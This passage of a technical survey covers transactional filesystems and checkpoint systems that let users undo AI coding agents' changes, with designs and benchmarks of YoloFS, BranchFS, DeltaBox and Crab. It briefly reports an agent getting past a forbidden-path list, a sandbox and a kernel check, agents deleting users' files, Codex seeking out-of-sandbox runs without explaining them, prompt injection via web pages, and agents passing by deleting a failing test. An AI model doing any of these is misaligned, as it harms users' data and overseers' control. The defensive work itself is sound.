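`clean.sh` exits normally, so the developer could have undone it only by opening a transaction in the shell before running it and inspecting the result before committing.

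Schmuck and Wyllie recorded 169,090 transactions during a week of normal use on 37 machines. Of these, 92% only read files, and half lasted 0.2 seconds or less. About 2.7% aborted, but only 128 of those tried to change files. The source-control program, which programmers used to hand in finished code, aborted 4 submissions and completed 14.

QuickSilver's programmers had to divide the work of long-running programs into shorter transactions. If a file-transfer server did all its work in one transaction, the files it received would stay locked until it exited, and a crash would delete them all. A long agent session would also need to be divided into shorter transactions.

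QuickSilver took 4% longer than AIX on a benchmark of copying, searching and compiling local files. Creating empty files took 2.4 times as long when one transaction covered all of them and 4.7 times as long when each had its own. QuickSilver ran on about 40 machines at IBM's Almaden laboratory, where some researchers used it as their main system for several years. IBM does not appear to have released it.

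### Transactions added to filesystems

Other researchers tried to avoid changing so much of the operating system. Inversion, a research filesystem from 1993, stored files in a database and let programs reach them as if they were on a network drive. Spillane, Gaikwad and colleagues (2009) point out in *Enabling Transactional File Access via Lightweight Kernel Extensions* that the user's computer keeps its own temporary copies of file data and may not check the database each time, so a program could write to part of a file that another program had since locked. No major operating system includes Inversion today.

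*Extending ACID Semantics to the File System*, by Wright, Spillane and colleagues, describes Amino, a 2007 prototype that also stored files in a database, but on the user's own computer. Amino intercepted other programs' system calls through Linux's debugging interface and handled them using the database. It treated each system call from an unmodified program as a separate transaction, so ten deletions by a script would be ten transactions. A programmer could modify a program to group several calls into one transaction. Adding four lines to CVS, a version-control program, stopped it from leaving lock files behind when a user interrupted it.

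The article reports that Amino was up to 46% faster than ext3 when both had to save every change safely to the drive. The figure is 27% on the project's web page, Stony Brook University's *Extending ACID Semantics to the File System*. Spillane and colleagues later concluded that Amino was too slow to replace ordinary filesystems. Intercepting calls slowed programs that made many calls, and the database handled large amounts of file data poorly. The project page lists Amino's papers but no code.

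Spillane and colleagues' next system, Valor, leaves files in an existing filesystem and keeps a log on a separate partition. Before a transaction overwrites part of a file, Valor logs which bits will change. If the old contents are `0110` and the new ones are `0011`, the record is `0101`, with a 1 wherever they differ. Flipping those bits converts either version into the other, so Valor can use one record for both undo and redo. Flipping them twice would reverse the change, so Valor also records the value of one changed bit in each section of the drive. After a crash, it can use that bit to tell which version the drive holds.

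Valor enforces its locks on all programs, including those that don't use transactions. Unlike TxOS, it can handle a transaction too large for memory. Overwriting a file with Valor took about 2.75 times as long as on ext3, mostly because of the extra writes to the log. Spillane and colleagues built the log for file contents but not the one they had designed for creating and deleting files, so the version they tested could not have reversed the deletions in `clean.sh`. Linux did not adopt Valor.

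In *TxFS*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built transactions for ordinary programs on the journal that many filesystems already have. A filesystem such as ext3 records changes in its journal on the drive before making them, so a crash cannot leave a rename half finished. They adapted SQLite and Git to use TxFS, and found that it protected both programs well against crashes with equal or better performance. Journals usually record new contents but not old ones, so the filesystem has to keep unfinished changes in memory, which Spillane and colleagues had wanted to avoid in Valor. The TxFS researchers published their code, but the main Linux kernel does not include it.

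### The transaction calls in Btrfs

Btrfs offered transaction calls in the main Linux kernel. Its developers added them for Ceph, a system that stores data across many computers. A program could mark the start and end of a group of changes that Btrfs should write to the drive together. The program could not abort the group, so the calls could protect Ceph from a crash but could not undo a mistake.

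Btrfs's developers later advised against using it to store Ceph's data. In *btrfs*, the note attached to a change that deprecated the calls, Borisov gave this as the reason and added that there did not seem to be a "widespread, legit use case" for them. The calls were also hard to use safely. They required administrator rights, and according to a code comment that Borisov later removed, only programs that "basically own the machine" should use them. Such programs also had to understand every way the calls could cause a deadlock or run out of space.

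The deprecated calls printed a warning asking anyone with a valid use to contact the developers. According to the note accompanying Borisov's removal of the calls, they had no known users and Ceph had stopped using them. Sage Weil, who created Ceph, approved the removal. According to btrfs-progs' *btrfs-ioctl*, it took effect in Linux 4.17, which came out in June 2018.

### Rewind, repair, replay

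Unlike these transactional systems, Brown and Patterson's email server can undo a completed mistake, and it keeps the good work done since. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly at nine in the morning, and it deletes genuine messages until noon. Recovery works as follows:

1. **Record.** Throughout the morning, a program between the users and the mail server logs each delivery and each request to read, move or delete a message. It gives every message a permanent identifier, because the mail server's own numbering can change.
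2. **Rewind.** At noon, the operator returns all of the server's storage to its state just before nine.
3. **Repair.** The operator corrects the filter. The operator could also replace the mail software or even the operating system.
4. **Replay.** The undo system sends the logged deliveries and requests to the repaired server. The genuine messages now pass through the filter, and any message a user moved that morning moves again.

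The log records what users asked for rather than how the server's files changed. If it recorded the file changes, replaying them would bring back the filter's mistakes.

Replay can change something a user has already seen, such as when the corrected filter removes a message the user read at ten. To detect this, the log contains a hash, a short code computed from what the server showed the user. If the replayed result doesn't match the hash, the system leaves a message in the user's mailbox with an apology and an explanation of the change. It doesn't do this for messages that newly appear, since recovering them is often the purpose of the repair.

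A user may also have acted on the old version. If someone read a message and deleted it, and the repair then changes its contents, the user might now want to keep it. The system therefore cancels the deletion and tells the user, who may have to delete the message again but won't lose one they would want to keep.

If a misconfigured server refuses a message, the system delays the final rejection. It tells the sender at once that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying, typically for four hours. If an operator fixes the problem in that time, the system can deliver the message during replay. It does not deliver the message after the final rejection, because the sender may already have responded in some other way. Brown and Patterson did not attempt to recall email that had left the server.

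Brown and Patterson's tests simulated 10,000 users at the busiest time of day. Rewinding took almost ten minutes because they copied the old files forward from a snapshot. The storage system's own restore command took eight seconds, but it would have destroyed all the later snapshots, and they wanted an operator to be able to undo the undo. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the requests had originally arrived, so half an hour of activity would take about 23 minutes to replay. Meanwhile, new mail waited in a queue, and users could read their mailboxes but not change them.

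A 120 GB drive could hold about three weeks of logged activity. In normal use, the system added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail. Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether it helped human operators. They published the source code and presented the email server as a proof of concept.

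## YoloFS: a filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review

TxOS can hold back a script's file changes until a commit, but it also holds back the script's output, which an agent's model needs to choose its next command. YoloFS, the Linux filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built after studying the 290 reports, holds back only the file changes. The model receives the output immediately, while edits and deletions stay in a staging area until the user commits them.

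YoloFS consists of a kernel module and a command-line program called `yolo`. It runs on top of an ordinary filesystem such as ext4, which does not have to support snapshots. It works with the standard kernels of Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. A hook in Claude Code, Copilot or Gemini CLI passes each of the agent's commands to `yolo run`, which starts the command with YoloFS as its root filesystem. Every path the command can open is therefore inside YoloFS, including system files and the user's home directory.

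### From an edit to a commit

OverlayFS keeps changed files in a directory tree that mirrors the original one, so it has to copy a file in order to rename it. YoloFS avoids this by keeping contents and paths apart, in three structures:

- The **file store** is a directory that holds changed and new files under numbers instead of names.
- The **override tree** is a map in the kernel's memory. It can point a path to a numbered file in the store, to a real file (perhaps one with another name), or to nothing if the agent has deleted the file. A path that is not in the tree leads to the real file of that name.
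- The **journal** is a file on the drive. The kernel adds a record to it whenever the tree changes.

Suppose a project contains `main.c`, `old.c` and `notes.txt`, and the agent's commands make four changes.

| Change | File store | Override tree | Journal record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit `main.c` | Gains file 1, an edited copy of `main.c` | `main.c` → file 1 | Stage `main.c` as file 1 |
| Delete `old.c` | No change | `old.c` → nothing | Delete `old.c` |
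| Rename `notes.txt` to `todo.txt` | No change | `todo.txt` → the real `notes.txt`; `notes.txt` → nothing | Rename `notes.txt` to `todo.txt` |
| Rename `main.c` to `app.c` | No change | `app.c` → file 1; `main.c` → nothing | Rename `main.c` to `app.c` |

If the agent now lists the directory, it finds `app.c` and `todo.txt`. The real project still has its three original files.

Neither rename copied any data, and renaming a 10 GB video or a whole directory would not either. The edit did copy data, because YoloFS copies an existing file into the store when a program first opens it for writing, unless the program empties the file as it opens it. Like OverlayFS, YoloFS may therefore copy a large file to change one line.

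When the user runs `yolo review`, the program replays the journal to rebuild the tree and compares each path in it with the real filesystem. The user sees only the net result, so a temporary file that the agent created and later deleted does not appear. The user then has three options:

- **Commit.** The program puts file 1 at `app.c`, moves the real `notes.txt` to `todo.txt`, and deletes `main.c` and `old.c`. If two files have exchanged names, it moves them through temporary names so that neither overwrites the other.
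- **Abort.** YoloFS clears the store, the tree and the journal. It has nothing to restore, because the real files never changed.
- **Decide later.** The changes stay staged. They survive a crash, because YoloFS can rebuild the tree from the journal.

YoloFS commits changes one path at a time, so a power failure partway through could leave some real files updated and others not. It also can't undo a commit, so someone who approves a bad change needs a backup or an ordinary filesystem snapshot to recover the old version.

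### Travelling back without losing history

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal and incrementing a counter. It tags each file in the store with the counter's value at the time it creates the file. If a program opens a file for writing and that file predates the latest marker, YoloFS makes a new version and keeps the old one.

After each command, `yolo` also shows the agent which files that command created, changed or deleted. Every journal record includes what its path pointed to before the change, so `yolo` can build this list from the records since the last marker, without replaying the whole session.

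Suppose an agent has edited `README` and then runs `clean.sh`:

1. Snapshot A marks the state after the edit to `README`.
2. `clean.sh` deletes the `build` directory and the source code. YoloFS takes snapshot B and shows the agent the list of deletions.
3. The agent notices that the source code is missing and travels back to A. The `yolo` program rebuilds the tree from the records before A, and the kernel replaces its current tree with that one. The kernel also adds a travel marker to the end of the journal.
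4. The agent deletes only `build`, and YoloFS takes snapshot C. Anyone who later travels to C gets the changes recorded before A and after the travel marker, but not those in between.

The script's deletions remain in the journal, where the user can inspect them, and the agent can still travel to snapshot B if going back to A was a mistake. In ZFS, rolling back to A would have destroyed B.

File access in YoloFS does not slow down as snapshots accumulate, because the kernel keeps only the current tree and never reads the journal during normal work. *TClone* (2026), a system for duplicating a live desktop session, avoids OverlayFS because that filesystem slows down as its layers accumulate.

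YoloFS's history takes up space. If an agent ran 20 commands that each added a line to the same 1 GB file, the store could end up with about 20 GB of old and new versions. Deleting real files also frees no space until the user commits.

### Why some reads need permission

Staging cannot undo a read. Once an agent has printed a private key, the key is in the model's context, and the agent or an attacker may send it elsewhere. YoloFS therefore controls access to sensitive files before a program opens them.

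A rule on a path can allow all access, refuse all access, or allow reading but not writing. It can also make YoloFS ask the user, either before any access or only before a write. Files and folders inherit the rule of the nearest folder above them unless they have their own. In Zhong and colleagues' set-up, YoloFS allowed work inside the project without asking, but asked before a command used the user's home directory.

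In the paper's example, an agent runs `cargo build` to compile a Rust project. Unknown to the agent, one of the project's dependencies contains a script that tries to read the user's SSH key, which is used to log in to other computers. The kernel pauses the script and shows the user the path, the type of access and the program's name. If the user refuses or doesn't answer in time, the read fails. YoloFS records the refusal in the journal and reports it to the agent, which can then try a different dependency.

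Rules about commands are harder to get right than rules about paths, which apply to every command. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex wrote a multi-line shell script and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting would have let `sed` edit any other file too.

YoloFS lets the user tighten or relax rules while the agent is working. Landlock, the Linux feature behind Codex's sandbox, lets a running process add restrictions but not remove them, so relaxing a rule requires restarting the process.

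These rules do not track a secret after a program has read it. In the clean-up example, the password was in a build log inside the project, so `clean.sh` could read it and email it to customers. The user could have blocked access to the log, but only if they had known in advance that it contained a password.

### Who may commit

An agent can travel between snapshots, because that affects only staged files, but it cannot commit, abort, change the access rules, or answer its own permission requests. The kernel blocks these four operations for any process whose root filesystem is YoloFS.

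If the agent could commit its own changes, it would commit harmful ones whenever it failed to recognise the damage or was following malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

The restriction depends on the agent staying inside YoloFS. One of the 290 reports describes Claude Code getting past a list of forbidden paths, a sandbox and a check in the kernel to finish its task. Zhong and colleagues did not test YoloFS with an agent that tried to escape from it.

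### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects of 10 to 41 lines to test whether agents would undo damage themselves. In each, they asked the agent to run a routine command that also did something destructive. For example, a formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Three commands were readable scripts, three were Makefiles that called a script, two hid the damage behind longer chains of scripts, and three were compiled programs without source code.

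A test program ran each agent in a simulated terminal, answered its permission requests according to a fixed policy, and checked the files afterwards. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026. With YoloFS, Claude Code received the list of changed files after every command but was not told to look for damage.

| Agent | Undid the damage | Left it staged | Damaged real files | Asked the user | Could not run the command |
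|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | – | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | – | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | – | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | – | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Codex's 11 requests would probably not have helped much. Its sandbox had blocked the commands, and it asked to run them outside the sandbox without telling the user what they would do to the files. Claude Code and Copilot each made one request, and these were better informed because Claude Code had decompiled the program and Copilot had read the packaging scripts.

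With YoloFS, the agent was good at spotting changes that did not fit the task. When a linter, a tool that checks code for errors, deleted two files, the agent found this unusual and travelled back to an earlier state. The three harmful changes it accepted looked like part of the task: a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, an installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a program meant to fix configuration files reset them. The deployment script was among the easiest to read, so the agent's mistake there had little to do with how well the script hid the damage.

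Eight successes in 11 tasks is encouraging, but even if the tasks were a random sample of such commands, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. A missing file is also easy to notice in a project of 41 lines. A real build may change thousands of files, and the agent would have to find the wrong deletion among them. The comparison doesn't show whether the list of changes or the ability to return to an earlier state mattered more, since the ordinary version of Claude Code had neither. Newer models might catch more of the damage, with or without YoloFS.

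*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, reports less favourable results for YoloFS, although agents corrected themselves at a similar rate. They reverted changes in 66 of 102 dangerous runs (65%), compared with 73% in Zhong and colleagues' tests. Of the 36 runs in which the agent reverted nothing, 33 ended in harm. The harm rate across all 102 runs was 35.3%, about four times that of Caper, the system the paper proposes. Caper uses a separate model to judge a command's effects before they become permanent. If it blocks a command, it reverses only that command and explains why. Agents completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks safely with Caper, but only 22.5% with YoloFS.

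*Shall We Approve?* also reports slightly more harm with YoloFS than with no approval step, 21.2% against 19.7%, because nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it. These figures appear to count damage that the agent left in place, with no user reviewing the staged files and rejecting it. They are therefore good evidence against relying on the agent's own judgement, but weaker evidence against YoloFS used as its designers intended.

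### Interruptions during routine work

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether YoloFS would get in the way. They gave the agents 112 tasks, each a single operation such as reading, moving or deleting a file. Some paths were inside the project, some were outside it, and some led elsewhere through symbolic links.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
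| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

The gap between 99% and 98% amounts to about one task. Most of the reduction in interactions came from work inside the project, where Claude Code averaged 0.8 requests without YoloFS and none with it. Outside the project, it averaged 1.1 without YoloFS and 0.9 with it.

The count covers permission requests but leaves out the final review. A user who reviewed and committed each of these small tasks separately would have 1.4 interactions per task instead of 0.4, more than with Claude Code alone. YoloFS saves effort only if one review covers many commands, as it would in a typical session, but that review takes longer than answering a permission request.

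### Speed

YoloFS read and wrote file contents about as fast as Ext4 alone. Zhong and colleagues tested this by reading and writing a 1 GB staged file in 4 KB pieces, and compared the results with those of OverlayFS and BranchFS, Wang and Zheng's research filesystem for agents. The last three columns show the change in speed from Ext4.

| Operation | Ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
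| Sequential read from the drive | 0.5 GB/s | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Sequential read from memory | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read from the drive | 0.03 GB/s | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Random read from memory | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% | −84% |

The file was already in the staging area, so these figures don't include the copy that YoloFS makes when a program first opens a real file for writing. At the speeds in the table, copying 1 GB would take two or three seconds.

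YoloFS was also faster than OverlayFS at most operations on names and directories, while BranchFS was more than 20 times slower than the others. Checking permissions added 4% to the time to look up a file's details and almost nothing to other operations.

In one test, file access in YoloFS stayed equally fast through hundreds of snapshots, while OverlayFS and BranchFS slowed down. OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots, far below its maximum of 500 layers, because the kernel limits the length of the text that lists the layers. Committing takes longer with more snapshots, in YoloFS as well.

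The most realistic test repeated a programmer's work on a series of changes to the Linux kernel, including searches, edits, rebuilds and Git commits. YoloFS took as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS, partly because the test had to remount it for every snapshot. BranchFS added more than two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

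An agent's user would hardly notice 3.5 seconds. YoloFS's designers got these results on one computer, but the design explains them well, since a program reads and writes a staged file almost directly after opening it.

### What the user has to catch

The kernel test also shows how large a review can become. Nobody can examine 100,000 changed files, most of which would be build output, and one wrongly deleted settings file could easily go unnoticed among them. YoloFS prompts users less often, but each decision covers more changes. Users who approve commands without reading them may well approve a long list of changes the same way.

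Source code is comparatively easy to review because programmers are used to comparing versions line by line. Reviewers need different views for other types of files. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a staging system for office work, shows changed cells for spreadsheets, individual slides for presentations and before-and-after previews for non-text files.

A change can also be harmful without looking like damage. An agent might add a line to a Makefile that does nothing until the developer next builds the project, outside YoloFS. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar staging system that applies extra checks when committing changes to files that other programs will later run, such as Makefiles and Git hooks.

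### Other programs and later edits

Until the user commits the agent's changes, programs outside YoloFS can read only the old files, so a developer's editor would not show the new code and a web server would keep serving the old pages. The agent can still run tests on its changes inside YoloFS, which it could not do if they were held in a Transactional NTFS transaction.

YoloFS does not lock real files, so the developer can keep working while the agent does. If both edit `main.c`, the commit installs the agent's version and would probably overwrite the developer's. An attentive developer could catch this during the review, which compares the agent's version with the current file and would show the developer's new lines as deleted. Zhong and colleagues leave merging such changes to other systems.

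Aegis OS combines edits from multiple agents itself, using a three-way merge. In Zhao's tests, it kept all edits that did not overlap and detected all ten conflicts where two agents had changed the same lines. But each agent works on a copy of the project folder, so Aegis OS has to block writes outside that copy, while YoloFS can stage them.

### Which losses YoloFS would have covered

Coding tools' hidden Git repositories could not undo harm outside the project, which 42% of the reports involved. YoloFS would stage the edits and deletions that caused some of this harm. It also stages changes to Git's own history, because it treats Git's files like any others. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, a user can therefore recover even if the agent has corrupted that history.

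The developer who lost 48,218 files was using Windows, where YoloFS does not run. On Linux with YoloFS, a script that followed links from an old mirror into the live project would have deleted files only in the staging area. The review would have listed tens of thousands of unexpected deletions, and the developer could have aborted them all without needing an earlier copy.

YoloFS would not have saved PocketOS, because the agent there deleted a volume through a cloud provider's API. In the clean-up example, it would protect the source code, but the database row would change and the emails would go out. A local database is safe only if the program that writes its files runs inside YoloFS. This is normally true of SQLite, but not of a database server that was already running.

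Restoring only the files can create a new inconsistency. In an example from *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of what it changed. If the user then discards the local changes, the report disappears but the database keeps the new records.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 12 research systems that promise recovery for agents and found that all the evidence for their guarantees came from benchmarks, with no reports of recovery in real operation. The published evidence for YoloFS also comes from benchmarks, and none of it measures how often a person reviewing a long session would notice a single unwanted change.

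## Branching and checkpointing whole sandboxes

YoloFS can return files to an earlier state, but running programs keep their own data in memory. Suppose an agent changes a web server's settings file, starts the server and then restores the old file. The server keeps using the changed settings until someone restarts it, so if the agent tests the website before then, the result will not match the settings on the drive.

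*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to start a small Linux system in QEMU, a program that simulates a computer. An old QEMU process still occupied the network port the agent needed, and the agent lost about three minutes repeatedly trying to kill it. Restoring files would not have freed the port.

A crash can cause the opposite problem, where the files are restored but the running programs are not. Wu and colleagues replayed recordings of agents at work, crashed each sandbox once at a random point, and restored only the conversation and the files. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, only 28% of Claude Code's tasks and 42% of those of another agent, iFlow-cli, still succeeded, though all had succeeded without a crash. On SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks, restoring the conversation and files recovered every task, since agents fixing bugs rarely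 leave programs running. File snapshots may therefore be enough for much ordinary programming.

The terminal has state too, such as the current directory and any variables the agent has set. *StateFork give agents a rewind button* (2026), from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, compares ways of saving state during a tree search, in which an agent tries several next steps and returns to the most promising point. Saving files alone did about as well as starting over 20 times. Saving files and process memory but not the terminal session did worse, because the checkpoints were slower and the missing session confused the agent. Waypoint, the group's system, saves all three, and it matched the 20 fresh runs in under ten minutes instead of more than two hours, then did better.

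### BranchFS: several attempts from one starting point

Wang and Zheng published BranchFS in February 2026. It deals only with files, but it lets an agent try several solutions at once without one attempt affecting another.

If an agent has three ideas for fixing a bug, BranchFS makes the project read-only and creates a branch for each idea. Each branch looks like a complete, writable copy of the project, but it starts as an empty directory, and BranchFS copies a file into it when a program first changes that file in the branch. Wang and Zheng could therefore create a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds whether the project held 100 files or 10,000.

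When a program opens a file in branch B, BranchFS looks in three places and uses the first version it finds:

1. B's own directory.
2. The directories of any branches that B grew out of, nearest first.
3. The original project.

If the agent deletes a file in B, BranchFS puts a tombstone marker in B's directory to hide the original, like a whiteout in OverlayFS.

Suppose B is the first to pass the tests. BranchFS then commits it as follows:

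1. It collects B's changed files and tombstones.
2. It applies the deletions to the parent, which here is the original project.
3. It copies the changed files to the parent.
4. It raises a counter on the parent, which makes A and C invalid.

A commit took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. Abandoning a branch was at least as quick, because BranchFS only has to delete the branch's directory. Wang and Zheng call the commit atomic, but they do not explain what happens if the power fails between steps 2 and 3.

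Because the parent cannot change and only one branch survives, nobody has to merge anything. Freezing the parent also prevents a commit from overwriting a developer's later edits, which can happen with YoloFS, but it means the developer cannot edit the project while the agent is exploring.

The first branch to pass the tests is not always the best, because an agent that deleted a failing test could easily finish before one that fixed the bug. Wang and Zheng's Python library for BranchFS can instead run several attempts and commit the one with the highest score, but a program still chooses, and the score may not reflect what the user wanted.

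BranchFS also leaves a gap in undo when a branch contains a symbolic link to an absolute path outside it, because the link leads to the real files. A script that followed the link could delete them, much as Claude Code's script followed Windows junctions into a live project.

Zhong and colleagues found that BranchFS wrote 85% more slowly than ext4, but in Wang and Zheng's tests it wrote slightly faster than an ordinary filesystem, at 631 MB/s against 576 MB/s. One reason is that BranchFS ignores programs' requests to save data to the drive until the commit. Wang and Zheng's tests also used larger pieces of data, 64 KB against 4 KB. BranchFS runs outside the kernel, which delays every request, and writing the same amount of data in smaller pieces takes more requests. A faster mode, which read at 82% of normal speed, avoids this delay only for files that the branch has not changed.

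Wang and Zheng proposed, but had not yet built, a new Linux system call, `branch()`, to handle running programs. It would give each attempt its own copy of memory as well as files, and end every program in the losing branches.

### DeltaBox: files and memory together

DeltaBox saves and restores files and process memory together. Dong and colleagues found that each step of an agent's search for bug fixes changed, on average, about 0.005% of the file state and 12.2% of the process memory. For a sandbox with 10 GB of files and 1 GB of memory, that would be 0.5 MB of files and 122 MB of memory. Saving only the changes is therefore worthwhile, though memory is harder to handle than files.

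For files, DeltaBox uses a modified OverlayFS that can switch layers while programs are running. At a checkpoint, it makes the writable layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer on top. A rollback restores the layers that were in use at the checkpoint, again with an empty writable layer on top.

A program may still have a file open from the old set of layers, so the modified OverlayFS numbers each switch and records the number with each file. When a program next uses an open file whose number is out of date, the kernel looks the file up again in the current layers. If the file existed only in the discarded work, the program can keep using a private copy, but the file does not return to the project.

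For memory, DeltaBox uses `fork`, a standard Linux call that duplicates a process. The call copies little memory up front because the two processes share it through copy-on-write.

DeltaBox takes a checkpoint while the agent is waiting for the model's next response:

1. The agent's process in the sandbox forks. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as a template.
2. DeltaBox freezes the current file layer and adds a new one.
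3. In the background, it writes the changed memory to the drive using CRIU, a Linux tool for saving running processes.

To roll back, it does the following:

1. It ends the current process.
2. It switches the file layers back and forks the template.
3. When both are ready, it lets the new process continue.

If the process resumed before its files were in place, it could read a file left by the attempt it was meant to abandon.

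The template works only for a process with a single thread and no other programs running beside it. If the agent has left a server running, DeltaBox uses the CRIU copy, which includes the server. It also uses that copy if it has deleted the template to save memory.

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, which save a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. They ran all three on their own server and replayed the same recorded searches, which averaged about 26 checkpoints and 28 rollbacks each. The last column compares the total running time with the time spent on the model's responses and the agent's actions alone.

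| System | Checkpoint | Rollback | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 1.01–1.02 times |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | 1.64–1.86 times |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | 1.74–2.04 times |

DeltaBox's checkpoints added no waiting time because they finished before the model responded. Rolling back from the CRIU copy took 9.29 milliseconds, still far less than the other two systems needed.

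Part of this advantage comes from restoring less. DeltaBox rolls back the agent's process and the project folder it manages, but not the virtual machine's kernel or files elsewhere in the machine. If an agent broke a system file, restoring the whole virtual machine would repair it and DeltaBox's rollback would not.

Keeping a template for every checkpoint also uses a lot of memory. In one search, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can limit the number of templates and skip the memory checkpoint after commands that only read files. In the search that Dong and colleagues examined, 77% of checkpoints followed such commands.

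### Crab: saving only what changed

Crab takes fewer checkpoints, whereas DeltaBox reduces the overhead of each one. Wu and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the agent turns they studied left no state needed for recovery. Crab identifies these turns by monitoring the system calls that programs in the sandbox make. At the end of each turn, it determines which changes persist, ignoring processes that have already exited.

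If only files have changed, Crab takes a ZFS snapshot. If processes have started, stopped or changed their memory, it saves them with CRIU. It can pair a new file snapshot with an older copy of the processes if they have not changed since. With Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, Crab saved nothing after 87% of turns, only files after 5%, and both files and processes after 8%.

Like DeltaBox, Crab takes checkpoints while the agent waits for the model. If the model responds before a checkpoint is complete, Crab holds back the response until the checkpoint finishes, so the agent cannot act before the earlier state is saved.

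The savings matter most when many sandboxes share a computer. ZFS snapshots took no more than 22 milliseconds even then, but saving 1 GB of process memory from each of 64 sandboxes at once took 47 seconds. With 96 sandboxes, saving everything after every turn made Claude Code's tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. With Crab, tasks took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crashes or checkpoints, even though each Crab run included a crash and a recovery.

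Skipping a checkpoint is safe only if Crab never misses a change. Wu and colleagues checked 2,063 turns by hand and found that Crab missed none of the 575 that changed files and none of the 99 that changed processes. These samples are too small to rule out a miss rate of about 0.5% for files or 3% for processes. Crab recovered every task in the crash tests.

They estimated that a rollback command would have cut the QEMU task from 434 seconds to 307. They got this figure by replacing the time the agent spent trying to clean up with the measured time of a rollback. The estimate therefore assumes that the agent would have rolled back at the right moments and to the right checkpoints.

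### Replit's snapshot engine

Replit's snapshot engine checkpoints customers' projects. Replit chose Btrfs for these projects in 2018 and later raised their storage limit from 1 GiB to at least 256 GiB. The larger limit leaves room for AI models and large software libraries, which an agent may install and later need to remove.

Replit's checkpoints also preserve installed packages and settings, but the company's list of their contents does not include the memory of running programs. Sprites, another sandbox service, also leaves memory out. Its checkpoints save everything the user has added on top of the base system's files, according to Sprites' *Checkpoints*. Losing memory is often tolerable for a web app, because the user can restart it from the restored files, but an agent halfway through a long calculation would lose its progress.

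A web app's code and database need to match after a rollback. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that a rollback restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory together, after a dialog box lists all three. Here, "memory" means the agent's notes about the project, not process memory. Replit's guide to checkpoints describes restoring the database as optional, so users should read the dialog box before confirming.

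The production database's separate history goes back seven days by default. A user can look through the old data without changing anything to find the moment just before a mistake. A point-in-time restore is riskier because the user can then go back further but not forward again, so choosing too early a time loses good data.

To return a live app's code and data to the same moment, a Replit user has to restore the database, roll the project back to the matching checkpoint and republish it, and Replit recommends that order. Until the app is republished, its newer code runs on the older, restored data. DeltaBox avoids this kind of mismatch by keeping the process paused, but a public website usually has to stay available.

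### Search and training compared with undo

Most of the research systems serve search or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks many times and reinforcing the attempts that score well. Both involve discarding many attempts. Reinforcement learning also needs many copies of the same starting point, and DeltaBox can create up to 64 of them in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. Crab is mainly for recovering from crashes, but Wu and colleagues also tested it for training. Guo and colleagues distinguish exploring alternatives, which makes agents more effective, from undoing mistakes, which makes them safer.

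Searching and undoing an agent's mistakes use much the same technology, but undo is easier in a search. A program scores each attempt immediately, so nobody has to notice a mistake days later. Nobody else is working in the sandbox, so a rollback cannot destroy a colleague's work. The search algorithm also determines which checkpoints might be needed again. DeltaBox deletes those that the search can no longer reach, but a user who discovers a problem later might need one of them.

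The speed results show that checkpointing is fast enough for a harness to save files and memory throughout a session. Over 100 commands, E2B's checkpoints would add nearly two minutes at the speed Dong and colleagues measured, and DeltaBox's would add almost nothing. Fast rollback is less important for undo, because a user who rolls back once after a mistake would barely notice the difference between 2 milliseconds and 425. The difference would add up in a search that rolls back constantly.

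*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether the restored state is sound. The study ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, rolled each run back to a random checkpoint, and counted only differences that could affect the task's outcome. It found no missing or contradictory state inside the sandbox with E2B, which restores the whole virtual machine. Hermes and Cline, two agents that mainly save project files, had missing state in 73% and 82% of runs, and contradictory state in about 70%. In Hermes, for example, a rollback can restore files from much earlier but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, so the agent may rely on test results for code that is no longer there.

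Those results support saving the whole sandbox, but they do not show that the checkpoints would survive a destructive agent. Crab keeps its checkpoints outside the sandbox, where a command such as `rm -rf` cannot reach them. DeltaBox stores its file layers and CRIU copies inside the same virtual machine as the agent, so an agent with administrator rights there could probably delete them. Dong and colleagues tested whether their layer switching worked correctly, but not whether it could withstand an agent that damaged the machine.

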